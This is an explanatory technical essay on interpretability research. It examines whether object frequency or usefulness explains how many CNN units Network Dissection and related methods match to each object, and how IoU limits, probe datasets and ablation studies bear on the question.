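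Bau and colleagues mostly report *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that have at least one unit. The 15 building units, nine people units and six lamp units of Places-CNN count as 30 detectors but only three unique detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues prefer the unique count because it better reflects the range of concepts in a layer. The unique count can't show whether more frequent objects have more units, because an object counts once whether it has one unit or 37. That comparison needs the number of units per object, as in the 2014 study.

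The number of units matched to an object is also a poor guide to how well they match it. In ResNet-152, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the number of units for each object and the average IoU of those units. An object with many units may therefore have many weak matches, in which case its count depends heavily on the cut-off.

For example, Gale and colleagues list the units that Network Dissection labels as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks. They tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which show buses, and measured each unit's precision on the 100 images that activated it most. The table shows how many bus units pass the usual cut-off and a stricter one, based on the rounded scores in their list.

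| Network and training set | Bus units, IoU of at least 0.04 | Bus units, IoU of at least 0.10 | Highest IoU | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

None of these 49 units would pass the 2014 rule of 75% precision on these photographs. The unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet has no buses among its top 100 images. Some of the others do far better than chance. Buses make up only 0.3% of the photographs, so a precision of 0.53 is more than 170 times the chance rate. Some disagreement between the two methods is expected, because one uses outlined scenes and the other uses ImageNet photographs.

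The cut-off can change which training set produces more units for an object. At 0.04, GoogLeNet has more bus units when trained on ImageNet than when trained on Places365, but at 0.10 the ImageNet version has half as many as the Places365 version. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks is stable across cut-offs, but they rank networks by totals over all concepts. Counts for single objects can be much less stable, and a correlation between object frequency and unit count depends on those counts.

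## How frequency affects the measurement itself

An object's frequency can influence the number of units matched to it in two ways. Its frequency in the training set may affect what the network learns, which is the frequency hypothesis. Its frequency in the probe dataset also affects the scores used to match units to objects after training. Objects that are common in one collection of scene photographs are usually common in others, so it is easy to mistake an effect of measurement for an effect of learning.

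### The limit on IoU

Network Dissection marks a fixed share of positions as active for every unit, however much of the pictures an object covers. Suppose the unit's mask covers a share q of all pixels and the object covers a share p. Their overlap can't exceed the smaller share, and the area covered by either can't be less than the larger share. Therefore:

highest possible IoU = min(p, q) / max(p, q)

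With q = 0.005 and a cut-off of 0.04, even a perfect unit passes only if p lies between 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 and 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125. This range is calculated from the definitions rather than measured in an experiment.

The same approach gives the chance level. The mask of an uninformative unit falls on the object no more often than on anything else, so the two overlap in a share pq of the pixels:

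IoU by chance = pq / (p + q − pq)

The IoU expected by chance is about 0.005 for p = 0.1 and 0.0008 for p = 0.001. It never exceeds q, so a unit shouldn't pass the 0.04 threshold by chance alone. Most units that pass are better than chance but imperfect. If a fraction x of a unit's mask lies on the object, its IoU exceeds 0.04 when x is greater than 0.04(p + q) / (1.04q). The table applies these formulas to the ADE20K pixel shares given earlier, as if ADE20K were the whole probe dataset.

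| Object | Pixel share | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the mask that must lie on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 20.9% | 0.024 | 0.0049 | cannot pass |
| sky | 12.1% | 0.041 | 0.0048 | 97% |
| building | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 82% |
| floor | 8.2% | 0.061 | 0.0047 | 67% |
| person | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| lamp | 0.26% | 0.52 | 0.0017 | 6% |

A unit that responds only to walls can't count as a wall detector, and a sky unit counts only if it responds to almost nothing else. A lamp unit counts even with 94% of its mask on other things. The remaining 6% is still well above chance, at more than 22 times the lamps' share of the pixels, whereas a building unit needs only about eight times the buildings' share. But because small objects need to fill so little of the mask, units with mixed responses can easily add to their counts, while such units hardly ever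 add to the counts of large objects.

These limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold using all of Broden but score objects only on its images from ADE20K and Pascal, another collection of labelled photographs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) count 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal, together about half of Broden. A unit that is active only in that half has q = 0.01 there, so both limits on p double and a perfect wall unit reaches an IoU of 0.048. The 2020 study of VGG-16 raised the share of active positions to 1%, which doubles the limits for all units.

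Enlarging the activation map also changes the area of the mask. When a single active position is surrounded by zeros, interpolation shrinks it almost to a point if its value barely exceeds the threshold, but can spread it to nearly four times its original area if its value is far above the threshold.

### Prevalence and precision

For the 0.54 correlation from 2014, Zhou and colleagues selected units by precision, not IoU, but precision also depends on frequency. An uninformative unit's top images are effectively a random sample, so its precision for an object equals the share of images that contain the object. By the counts given earlier, walls appear in about 53% of ADE20K images and people in 25%. Buses made up 0.3% of the ImageNet photographs on which Gale and colleagues tested bus units. To reach 75% precision, a unit must therefore do 1.4 times better than chance for walls, 3 times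 for people and 250 times for buses.

Objects that occur together make this worse. The top images of a sofa unit are mostly living rooms, and nearly all living rooms have walls, so the unit's precision for walls is close to 100% when measured on whole images. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by showing workers only the region that activated the unit. A random point in ADE20K lies on a wall about 21% of the time and on a person 2% of the time. A region is larger than a point, so it shows these objects somewhat more often, but still less often than a whole image does. The sofa unit's regions also contain less of the wall, and workers who see 60 sofas are unlikely to name the theme "wall".

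Measuring precision over a fixed number of top images also limits the precision a unit can reach for a rare object. If only 20 of the probe images contain the object, even a perfect unit for it has a precision of at most 20/60, or 33%, because other images fill the remaining 40 places. A precision above 75% requires at least 46 images of the object. That is 0.02% of a pool of about 208,000 images, like the one Zhou and colleagues assembled, so the rule excludes only the rarest objects. In a pool of 10,000, it would exclude every object that appears in fewer than about one image in 200.

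### Missing and merged labels

An object that is missing from the probe dataset's vocabulary has a unit count of zero, whatever the network has learned. Most missing objects are rare, since annotators are less likely to have come across them. Counting these objects as having no units therefore strengthens the correlation between frequency and unit count, even though nobody has tested whether the network has units for them.

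The IoU cut-off is a much stricter requirement than Broden's minimum of ten images per label. To pass, an object must cover at least 0.0002 of the pixels in the roughly 30,000 images with object labels, which is about six full pictures' worth. An object that appears in only ten images would have to fill 60% of each on average, while one that appears in 491, the average for an object class, would have to fill only 1.2%. Small objects can fail even when they are common. Forks take up 0.09% of the picture on average in SUN, so at that size about 6,600 pictures would have to contain one before a fork unit could pass.

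Merging or splitting an object's names changes the IoU more when the object is rare. Suppose half the annotators write "sofa" and the other half "couch", and one unit responds equally to both. If these objects cover 6% of the pixels and the unit's whole mask lies on them, splitting the label lowers the IoU from 0.083 to 0.077. If they cover only 0.04% and lie entirely inside the mask, splitting the label lowers the IoU from 0.08 to 0.04, and the unit no longer passes the threshold.

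When researchers match words to classes by hand, as in the 2014 study, merging two classes adds together their frequencies and their unit counts. Merging classes freely can therefore strengthen the correlation.

### The same network with two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 scene network trained on Places365, once with the ADE20K part of Broden and once with the Pascal part. In the layer before the output, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. Of these, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

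The appendix lists the labels of all 123 units, so one can tally approximate unit counts for the same network:

| Object | Units with ADE20K | Units with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| bus | 2 | 11 |
| airplane | 5 | 10 |
| horse | 0 | 4 |
| mountain | 6 | 5 |
| sofa | 5 | 2 |
| bed | 6 | 1 |
| pool table | 7 | 0 |

With ADE20K, beds have three times as many units as buses, but with Pascal they have one-eleventh as many. The training set was the same in both cases, so its object frequencies can't explain the difference.

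A unit that responds to several objects might correctly get a different label from each dataset, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both labels. Scores for the same object also vary widely between datasets. Unit 257 matches buses with an IoU of 0.279 in Pascal, but its IoU for buses in ADE20K is at most 0.042, the score of its best label there, "tent". The seven units that both datasets label as bus or airplane detectors all score two to five times higher with Pascal.

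The ADE20K labels are also consistent with the limit for large objects. Walls, sky, buildings and floors together make up about half of ADE20K's pixels, yet at least 122 of the 123 units have other labels. The network may have had few units for these objects anyway, so this doesn't prove that the limit is responsible.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets, including prevalence, explain the conflicting labels. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. The datasets also differ in vocabulary and in how they show scenes. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room. The experiment therefore shows that unit counts depend heavily on the probe dataset, but not how much of that dependence is due to frequency.

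### Scores that correct for chance

An invented unit isolates the effect of prevalence. Suppose that at a fixed threshold it responds to 80% of images with dogs and 3% of images without them, in any dataset. Its precision is then:

precision = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.03(1 − p))

where p is now the share of images with dogs. The table shows this and three other scores, calculated on whole images, at the two prevalences that Ramaswamy and colleagues report.

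| Score | Dogs in 12.0% of images | Dogs in 0.5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| IoU | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Informedness | 0.77 | 0.77 |

If a detector must have at least 75% precision, this unit counts as a dog detector at the prevalence of dogs in Pascal but not at their prevalence in ADE20K. Only informedness, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, is the same at both. Correlation corrects for chance, since it is zero for an uninformative unit at any prevalence, but an informative unit's correlation still falls as the object becomes rare.

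Informedness has a different weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most measures that failed their tests did so because they handle rare concepts poorly. Informedness is a rescaled form of one of these measures, which often failed to detect missing labels. Suppose a unit responds to exactly the 0.1% of images that contain an object, and half of the object's labels are then deleted. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, but informedness drops only to 0.9995, because the images that now count as false alarms are a tiny fraction of all images without the label. Informedness therefore allows a fair comparison between common and rare objects, but it gives a dog detector nearly the same score for "dog" as for "brown dog" when both are rare.

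In a separate trial on units whose function was already known, correlation was better than any other measure at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones. It achieved 0.88 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU. Most of those units were in output layers, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently.

Another option is to calculate precision as if every object were equally common. Ramaswamy and colleagues do this with normalized average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds after setting every concept's prevalence to the same value. They used 1/365 when comparing Broden concepts with scene categories. At this prevalence, the invented dog unit has a precision of 7% in both datasets, because the result no longer depends on how many dogs each dataset contains.

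### Choosing the probe images

Instead of correcting the score, researchers can balance the images by drawing a separate sample for each object, half with the object and half without. An uninformative unit then has a precision of 50% for every object. Separate samples are needed because it is hardly possible to make all objects equally common in one set of scenes, since nearly every added picture of an armchair also adds a wall and a floor. Objects would still differ in size, so a balanced IoU test would also have to equalize the share of pixels each object covers.

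However, the way researchers choose images can introduce new errors. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common shortcut that scores a unit on 25 of its most activating images and 25 random ones. When they added false labels, correlation fell for nearly all units with ordinary sampling but for only 60% with the shortcut. They also warn against relying solely on generated images. Researchers usually assume the other images in such a test don't contain the object, but some do.

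Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training set. To check the resemblance, they retrained only the last layer of the scene network on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained network gave the original answer for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to the training set, Places365, but still differs from it considerably.

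This advice has a drawback for the frequency question. If each object is as common in the probe set as in the training set, a correlation between frequency and unit counts could come from learning or from measurement. A probe set with different frequencies can separate the two, but if it contains kinds of pictures unfamiliar to the network, the problem with Pascal returns. One solution is to resample a dataset such as ADE20K several times, making some objects more common and others rarer while keeping the same kinds of pictures. Changes in the counts between samples come from the measurement, so only the part of the counts that stays stable can reflect training.

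The 2014 study can't be used to separate the effect of frequency on which detectors emerge from its effect on the measurement. About half of the images in the study's pool came from SUN, and so did the object frequencies. If the 60 top images shown to workers for each unit came from that pool, as they probably did, an object that was unusually common in SUN had both a higher frequency and more chances to appear among a unit's top images.

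## Frequency against usefulness: the measured correlations

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. They counted the pool5 units in Places-CNN matched to each object and correlated these counts with two quantities computed from the annotated SUN photographs. The correlation was 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness, meaning the number of scene categories for which the object is the most informative one. In separate linear fits, frequency would account for 29% of the variation in unit counts and usefulness for 71%. The measurement is imperfect, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a later vision network.

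Both correlations describe how the 141 object units are divided among objects: 15 detect buildings, while most objects have no unit. They don't explain why the other 115 units detect no object. There is no similar pair of correlations for ImageNet-CNN. Zhou and colleagues note only that its units, including the 15 for dogs, tend to follow the categories it was trained to name.

### Scoring usefulness

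To score usefulness, Zhou and colleagues used the object labels in SUN and not the network itself. For each object class, they measured how well that class alone could classify scenes. They then counted how often each object came out as the most informative. If a(o, s) is how well object o separates scene category s from the others, the score is:

I(o) = number of scene categories s for which a(o, s) is higher than for any other object

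If each of the 205 categories has one winner, the scores of all the objects add up to 205. Zhou and colleagues don't specify the classifier or how they measured its performance.

A hypothetical collection illustrates how this score differs from frequency. It has 100 pictures in each of 20 scene categories, one of which is bedrooms.

| | Wall | Bed |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms that contain it (out of 100) | 96 | 94 |
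| Other pictures that contain it (out of 1,900) | 1,140 | 57 |
| All pictures that contain it | 1,236 | 151 |
| Chance that a picture containing it is a bedroom | 8% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy for "bedroom" | 68% | 95.5% |

The chance that a picture shows a bedroom is 5%. Knowing that it contains a wall raises this only to 8%, but knowing that it contains a bed raises it to 62%. The bed is therefore a better clue than the wall and may be the best clue for bedrooms. An object scores only for the categories in which it is the best clue, so if stoves are the best clue for kitchens, bookcases for libraries and so on, walls can be the most frequent object in the collection and still score zero. Frequency predicts about eight times as many wall units as bed units, whereas usefulness predicts more bed units. Likewise, the minimal images of real bedrooms usually kept the bed but not the wall.

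But the example depends on what "useful" means. Suppose that walls appear in every picture of 12 indoor categories and in none of the eight outdoor ones, and that beds appear in every bedroom and nowhere else. Knowing whether a picture contains a wall then provides 0.97 bits of information about its category, compared with only 0.29 bits for a bed. Walls help a little with all 20 categories, whereas beds only distinguish bedrooms from the rest. A network that combines many clues could benefit from both, yet the wall scores zero on the 2014 measure, which evaluates objects one at a time and counts only how often each ranks first.

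The score also favours objects that are the best clue to many categories over objects that are a perfect clue to one. A carousel that identifies amusement parks perfectly earns one point, while buildings can earn a point for each of several kinds of street and square, even if they are a mediocre clue to each. This may partly explain why the score matches the unit counts so well. An object that helps with many categories probably also comes in many forms, and separate units in Places-CNN often respond to different forms of one object.

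### How firm the two figures are

Zhou and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they don't say how many objects they included or which correlation coefficient they used. Their plots show the 50 most frequent objects. If those 50 were the sample and the coefficient was Pearson's, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, the usual approximation (Fisher's transformation) gives these 95% intervals:

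| Number of objects | Interval for frequency (0.54) | Interval for usefulness (0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.93 |

With 50 objects, the intervals narrowly miss overlapping. Williams's test is more suitable than comparing intervals because it accounts for the fact that both correlations involve the same unit counts. For 50 objects, it gives a t value of at least 3.0, however strongly frequency and usefulness are correlated. If the true correlations were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

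These calculations assume roughly bell-shaped data, but object frequencies have a long tail and many unit counts are zero, so a few objects can dominate the result. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of objects, not the uncertainty from training a single network.

The relationship between frequency and unit count may also be nonlinear. Suppose that 50 objects follow Zipf's law and that their unit counts rise exactly linearly with the logarithm of frequency. Frequency would then fully determine the counts, yet Pearson's correlation between the counts and the raw frequencies would be only about 0.84 (the match with the figure for usefulness is a coincidence). Nonlinearity could therefore account for some of the gap between 0.54 and 1.

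Error in the SUN frequencies could also explain the low figure. To reduce a true correlation of 0.84 to 0.54 on its own, this error would have to make up about 59% of the variation in measured frequency. Sampling error can hardly be that large for the most common objects, which have many labelled examples. The usefulness scores probably contain more sampling error, because with about 40 pictures per category, chance may decide which of two similar clues comes first.

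A more serious possibility is that the correlation uses the wrong measure of frequency. The 2014 frequencies are most likely instance counts. In ADE20K, instance counts rank people above buildings, but Places-CNN has more units for buildings than for people. Image counts or pixel shares, which rank buildings first, might have correlated with the unit counts much better than 0.54, but Zhou and colleagues report only one kind of frequency.

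The correlations also depend on which objects are sampled. A sample limited to the 50 most frequent classes leaves out the thousands of rare classes that presumably have no units. Including the rare classes would probably raise both correlations, because it would add a large cluster of objects that score close to zero on everything. But the correlations would then also reflect how well frequency separates objects that have units from objects that don't. Frequency might do that well and still be poor at predicting which common objects have the most units.

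The data therefore support the claim that, in this network, the 2014 usefulness score predicts unit counts better than the frequency measure does. They don't support the study's stronger conclusion that "only informative objects for specific scene recognition tasks will emerge". Even if the correlation of 0.84 is accurate, it leaves 29% of the variation unexplained.

### Separating frequency from usefulness

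Frequency might predict unit counts only because frequent objects tend to be useful. The standard way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related among cases that have the same value of a third. For unit count u, frequency f and usefulness i, it is:

r(u, f | i) = [r(u, f) − r(u, i) × r(f, i)] / √[(1 − r(u, i)²) × (1 − r(f, i)²)]

The first two correlations are 0.54 and 0.84. Zhou and colleagues don't report the third correlation, r(f, i) between frequency and usefulness, but the answer depends heavily on it.

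| Correlation between frequency and usefulness | Frequency and unit count, usefulness held constant | Usefulness and unit count, frequency held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | −0.41 | 0.81 |

If frequency and usefulness correlate at 0.4, frequency still has a substantial partial correlation with unit count, 0.41, after controlling for usefulness. This shrinks to 0.08 if they correlate at 0.6 and disappears at about 0.64. At 0.8 it is negative, which would mean that among equally useful objects, the more frequent ones have fewer units. The published figures are compatible with all of these values. The partial correlation for usefulness, in the right-hand column, varies much less. It can't fall below 0.76 however strongly frequency and usefulness correlate, so frequency alone can't account for the link between usefulness and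 unit count.

An object has to occur to be informative, so usefulness requires a minimum frequency, although a high frequency doesn't guarantee usefulness. For example, if an object is the best clue in ten of 205 equally large categories and appears in 80% of their pictures, it must be in at least 3.9% of all pictures. Frequency would therefore still matter even if the missing correlation turned out to be about 0.64.

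Frequency can thus affect unit counts through usefulness, and holding usefulness constant removes this part of its effect. Suppose that frequency makes objects useful, that usefulness alone determines how many units they get, and that frequency and usefulness correlate at 0.643. Given the correlation of 0.84 between usefulness and unit count, frequency and unit count would then correlate at 0.643 × 0.84 = 0.54, the reported figure. The partial correlation would be zero because frequency affects unit count only through usefulness, but making an object more common would still give it more units.

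Error in the scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making frequency appear to have an effect of its own. If the count of first places is only a rough measure of how useful an object is to the network, holding that count constant does not remove all differences in usefulness, and frequency may be correlated with the differences that remain.

### The opposite order in a text network

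The closest parallel to the 2014 comparison is a study of language networks, *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019). Na, Choe and colleagues studied convolutional networks that process text one character at a time. Their main example is a network that sorts news items from the AG News dataset into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They asked why some words have many units and most have few or none, and tested the same two explanations. In the last layer, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training text and 0.492 with its effect on the network's errors. Frequency was the better predictor, the reverse of the result for scenes.

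For each unit, Na and colleagues found the ten training sentences that activated it most. They split these sentences into phrases, words and parts of words, and called each piece a concept. They then repeated each concept until the text was as long as an average training sentence, and measured how strongly this text activated the unit. The three concepts that activated the unit most became its labels. A concept's unit count is the number of units that have it as a label.

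Frequency here is the share of texts that contain the concept. To measure usefulness, Na and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the concept with meaningless characters and computed how much the network's average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, changed. Their printed formula subtracts the loss without the concept from the loss with it, which would give helpful concepts negative values. Since they interpret large positive values as a sign of importance, they presumably subtracted in the other order.

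This measure of usefulness already includes frequency. Removing a word changes nothing in sentences that don't contain it, so:

average change in loss = share of sentences with the concept × average change in those sentences

Suppose that "said" occurs in 20% of sentences and that removing it raises the loss on those sentences by 0.01. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.002. If "quarterback" occurs in 0.1% of sentences and removing it raises the loss by 0.5, its score is 0.0005, although it reveals far more about the topic. Even though this measure includes frequency, it predicts unit counts less well than frequency alone.

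One likely reason is that text is redundant. A report on a football match contains a dozen words that reveal its topic, so removing any one of them hardly changes the answer, and the measure underestimates how useful each word is. The 2014 score avoids this problem because it tests each object without the rest of the scene. Another possible reason is that, with only four topics, many words could identify each one, and a network may form units for the words it encounters most often. No experiment supports either explanation.

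The labelling method also favours frequent words to some extent, because a concept can become a label only if it occurs in a unit's top ten sentences. If those sentences were a random sample, a word found in 10% of all sentences would be among them 65% of the time, and a word found in 0.1% of sentences only 1% of the time. Na and colleagues acknowledge that, with far more concepts than units, their approach tends to find concepts that are frequent or important for the task. They then correlate these same two properties with the unit counts.

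They also tried several other ways of matching concepts to units and rejected them as biased. One was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a concept occurs in a unit's top sentences with how often it occurs overall. A word that occurs in all ten top sentences and in 10% of the whole collection has a ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10. A long phrase that occurs in just one of the top sentences, and nowhere else in a collection of 100,000, has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The measure therefore nearly always picks long, rare phrases, even in early layers whose units can't take in that much text. Comparing a unit's average activation with and without the concept led to a similar bias, because the average for a phrase that occurs only once can be very high by luck.

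If Na and colleagues had kept one of these measures, rare phrases would have received many of the labels, and the correlation with frequency would probably have been much lower than 0.732. Repeating each concept to a standard length avoids the bias toward long phrases, but they didn't test whether it creates a bias toward common words. As with images, part of the correlation may come from the matching method.

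In an appendix, they extend the comparison to networks that classify restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative, sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, or translate English into other languages. They describe both frequency and effect on the loss as closely related to unit counts in every dataset. According to the appendix, the main analysis used a network translating English news into French, but according to the main text, the two correlations came from the AG News classifier, so it isn't entirely clear which network produced them.

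The text results used different data, a different matching method and a different measure of usefulness, so they don't refute the 2014 finding. But they mean the order found in Places-CNN isn't a general rule for convolutional networks. The definition of "useful" may matter as much as the difference between pictures and text.

### Evidence from later vision networks

The closest thing to a replication on images is a study of object parts, such as wheels and heads. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2016) examined an AlexNet trained to locate objects in photographs. For each of 105 kinds of part, they searched for the combination of units in the fifth layer that detected it best. They scored each combination by average precision, which reflects both how many examples of the part it finds and how many of its detections are correct.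 They found detectors for 34 of the 105 parts, using a threshold they consider generous.

A part's usefulness was measured by blacking it out in every picture and recording how much the score for the correct object fell. This fall correlated 0.65 with average precision, so the network tended to detect useful parts better. But the fall correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with the part's average size relative to its object. Blacking out a horse's torso removes much more of the picture than blacking out an ear, and large parts may also be easier to detect. Controlling for size, the correlation between usefulness and average precision would be 0.32 if size correlates with average precision at 0.6, and about zero if it correlates at 0.75.

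Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well units detect a part, not how many units detect it, and they didn't test frequency. But frequency is part of their explanation of what makes a part useful. Doors and wheels are the most useful parts for recognizing cars, but wheels matter little for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in the photographs. They suggest that the network relies on parts that are clearly visible in many examples of an object, and on parts that look alike from one example to the next, such as the torsos of horses, which vary less than those of dogs. The first suggestion supports the idea that frequency works partly by making parts more useful.

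*HINT* (2022), a study of which units contribute to recognizing broad concepts, found fewer units for "plant" in a 768-unit layer of the Inception v3 network and suggests that this may reflect the small share of plant images in the training data. But it also notes that the data included few categories of plants, so telling plants apart was less useful to the network. As with the dog units in ImageNet-CNN, either frequency or usefulness could explain the result. The study doesn't report a correlation.

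Other results show that the training pictures and labels don't fully determine the detector counts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba applied Network Dissection to an AlexNet and a ResNet, both trained on Places, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. Water had the most object detectors in the AlexNet, and airplanes had the most in the ResNet. If the counts depended only on object frequency, or on the number of categories for which an object is informative, the same object should have the most detectors in both networks. The airplane result is surprising on either account, because only five of the 365 scene categories in the later version of Places relate to aviation. The method for matching units to objects may be partly responsible, since it makes it hard for units to count as detectors of very large objects.

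The ResNet also had many more units. It had 774 object detectors for 84 objects, while the AlexNet had 81 for 40. That is more than nine times as many detectors but only about twice as many objects, so most of the additional detectors were for objects that already had one. Neither frequency nor usefulness alone can predict how much duplication a given network will have.

The training method can also affect how many detectors emerge. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained one AlexNet normally and another with dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer at each training step. The second network had far fewer units that matched any concept, although the pictures and labels were the same. The random starting point seems to matter less for the totals. In their 2017 study of Network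 Dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet from three further random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors and of different concepts each time. They don't report whether the same objects had the most units each time, which one would need to know to judge the 2014 correlations.

The counts also depend on how detailed the labels are. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) labelled the 512 units of a ResNet-18, first with single concepts and then with formulas that combine several. With single concepts, each label used applied to 2.61 units on average, and 42% of labels applied to only one. With formulas of up to three concepts, the average fell to 1.03, and 97% of labels applied to only one unit. If every unit has its own label, every count is one, and there is no variation for frequency to predict. Six lamp units may all detect the same thing or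 may each detect something different, and both 2014 correlations assume that they detect the same thing.

### What happens when units are removed

The usefulness account assumes that the network uses its object units to recognize scenes. Correlations can't establish this, but researchers can test it by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero and seeing which scenes the network then gets wrong.

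*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* measured how much scene recognition depends on each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each scene category, the researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed recognition of that category in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures, half of which showed the category, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

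| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the four units, the network lost more than half its advantage over guessing, and without 20 it lost nearly all of it. The 20 units alone were almost enough to recognize ski resorts. Other categories gave similar results. On average, removing a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

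Trees and houses appear in many kinds of scene, so neither would be a good clue to a ski resort on its own, but they become useful in combination with snow and mountains. The 2014 score tests one object at a time, so it may underrate common objects like these.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed that removing a unit that responds selectively to one category hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy for some categories. The small overall change was the basis for an earlier objection that such units seem to matter little. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 categories of equal size, those two losses together lower overall accuracy by just 0.1 points. Removing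 a waterfall unit cut accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one category when removed.

The objects a unit matches also give some indication of which scene categories depend on it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores for all the concepts, which scene category's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. Trained on units from three networks, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units in two others, compared with 0.3% for random guesses among the 365 categories.

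Ablation therefore supports one claim of the usefulness account, that the network relies on its object units to tell scenes apart. It doesn't explain why one object gets fifteen units and another none. If frequency had determined the number of units per object, the units for frequent objects would still matter to the task, because training adjusts all units to reduce errors. A proper test would have to compare objects that are equally frequent but differ in usefulness, or equally useful but differ in frequency.

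The VGG-16 study comes closer to addressing how many units an object gets. It found that the units important to many scene categories are also the ones that match a concept best, and the 2014 usefulness score similarly counts categories. But how well a unit matches its object is different from how many units the object has. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the two in ResNet-152, so the number of units explains less than 1% of the variation in the match. Even if frequency did give an object more units, those units wouldn't necessarily detect it any better.

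## What happens when the training data or the task changes

The 2014 correlations compare different objects within one trained network. They can't show what would happen to the lamp units if lamps became rarer, because lamps differ from walls and carousels in size, shape and usefulness as well as frequency. To find out, researchers have to change the training and then examine the units again.

A clean test could use, for example, three versions of a training set, each with 1,000 photographs of bedrooms and 1,000 of kitchens, chosen so that only the lamps differ between versions.

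| Version | Bedrooms with a lamp | Kitchens with a lamp | All pictures with a lamp | Balanced accuracy using lamps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| C | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

Lamps are more common in B than in A, but they don't help to tell bedrooms from kitchens in either version. B and C have equally many pictures with lamps, but a lamp is a good clue only in C. If frequency alone determined the number of lamp units, B and C would produce equally many and A would produce fewer. If usefulness alone determined it, A and B would produce equally many and C would produce more. Each version would need several networks, since counts can vary by chance. Published experiments tend to change several of these factors at once.

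### Moving a network between ImageNet and Places

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on a different dataset. In their 2017 study of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. They labelled the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Places365, one dog unit became a horse detector, another became a cow detector, and a unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

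Frequency and usefulness both predict these changes. Places has scene categories such as pasture and corral, which often show horses and cows, so the new pictures contain more of these animals and the new labels make them useful to detect. Dogs presumably become rarer, and the network no longer has to tell breeds apart. As in the comparison of Places-CNN with ImageNet-CNN, the pictures and the labels changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of usefulness.

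About half of the 256 units kept their concept, 139 in the move to Places and 135 in the move to ImageNet. Of the 117 that changed in the move to Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight showed no clear similarity. What a unit detects after fine-tuning therefore depends partly on what it detected before, and a dog unit may become a horse unit because horses look somewhat like dogs. Although it kept so many old units, the fine-tuned network reached almost the same accuracy as one trained from scratch.

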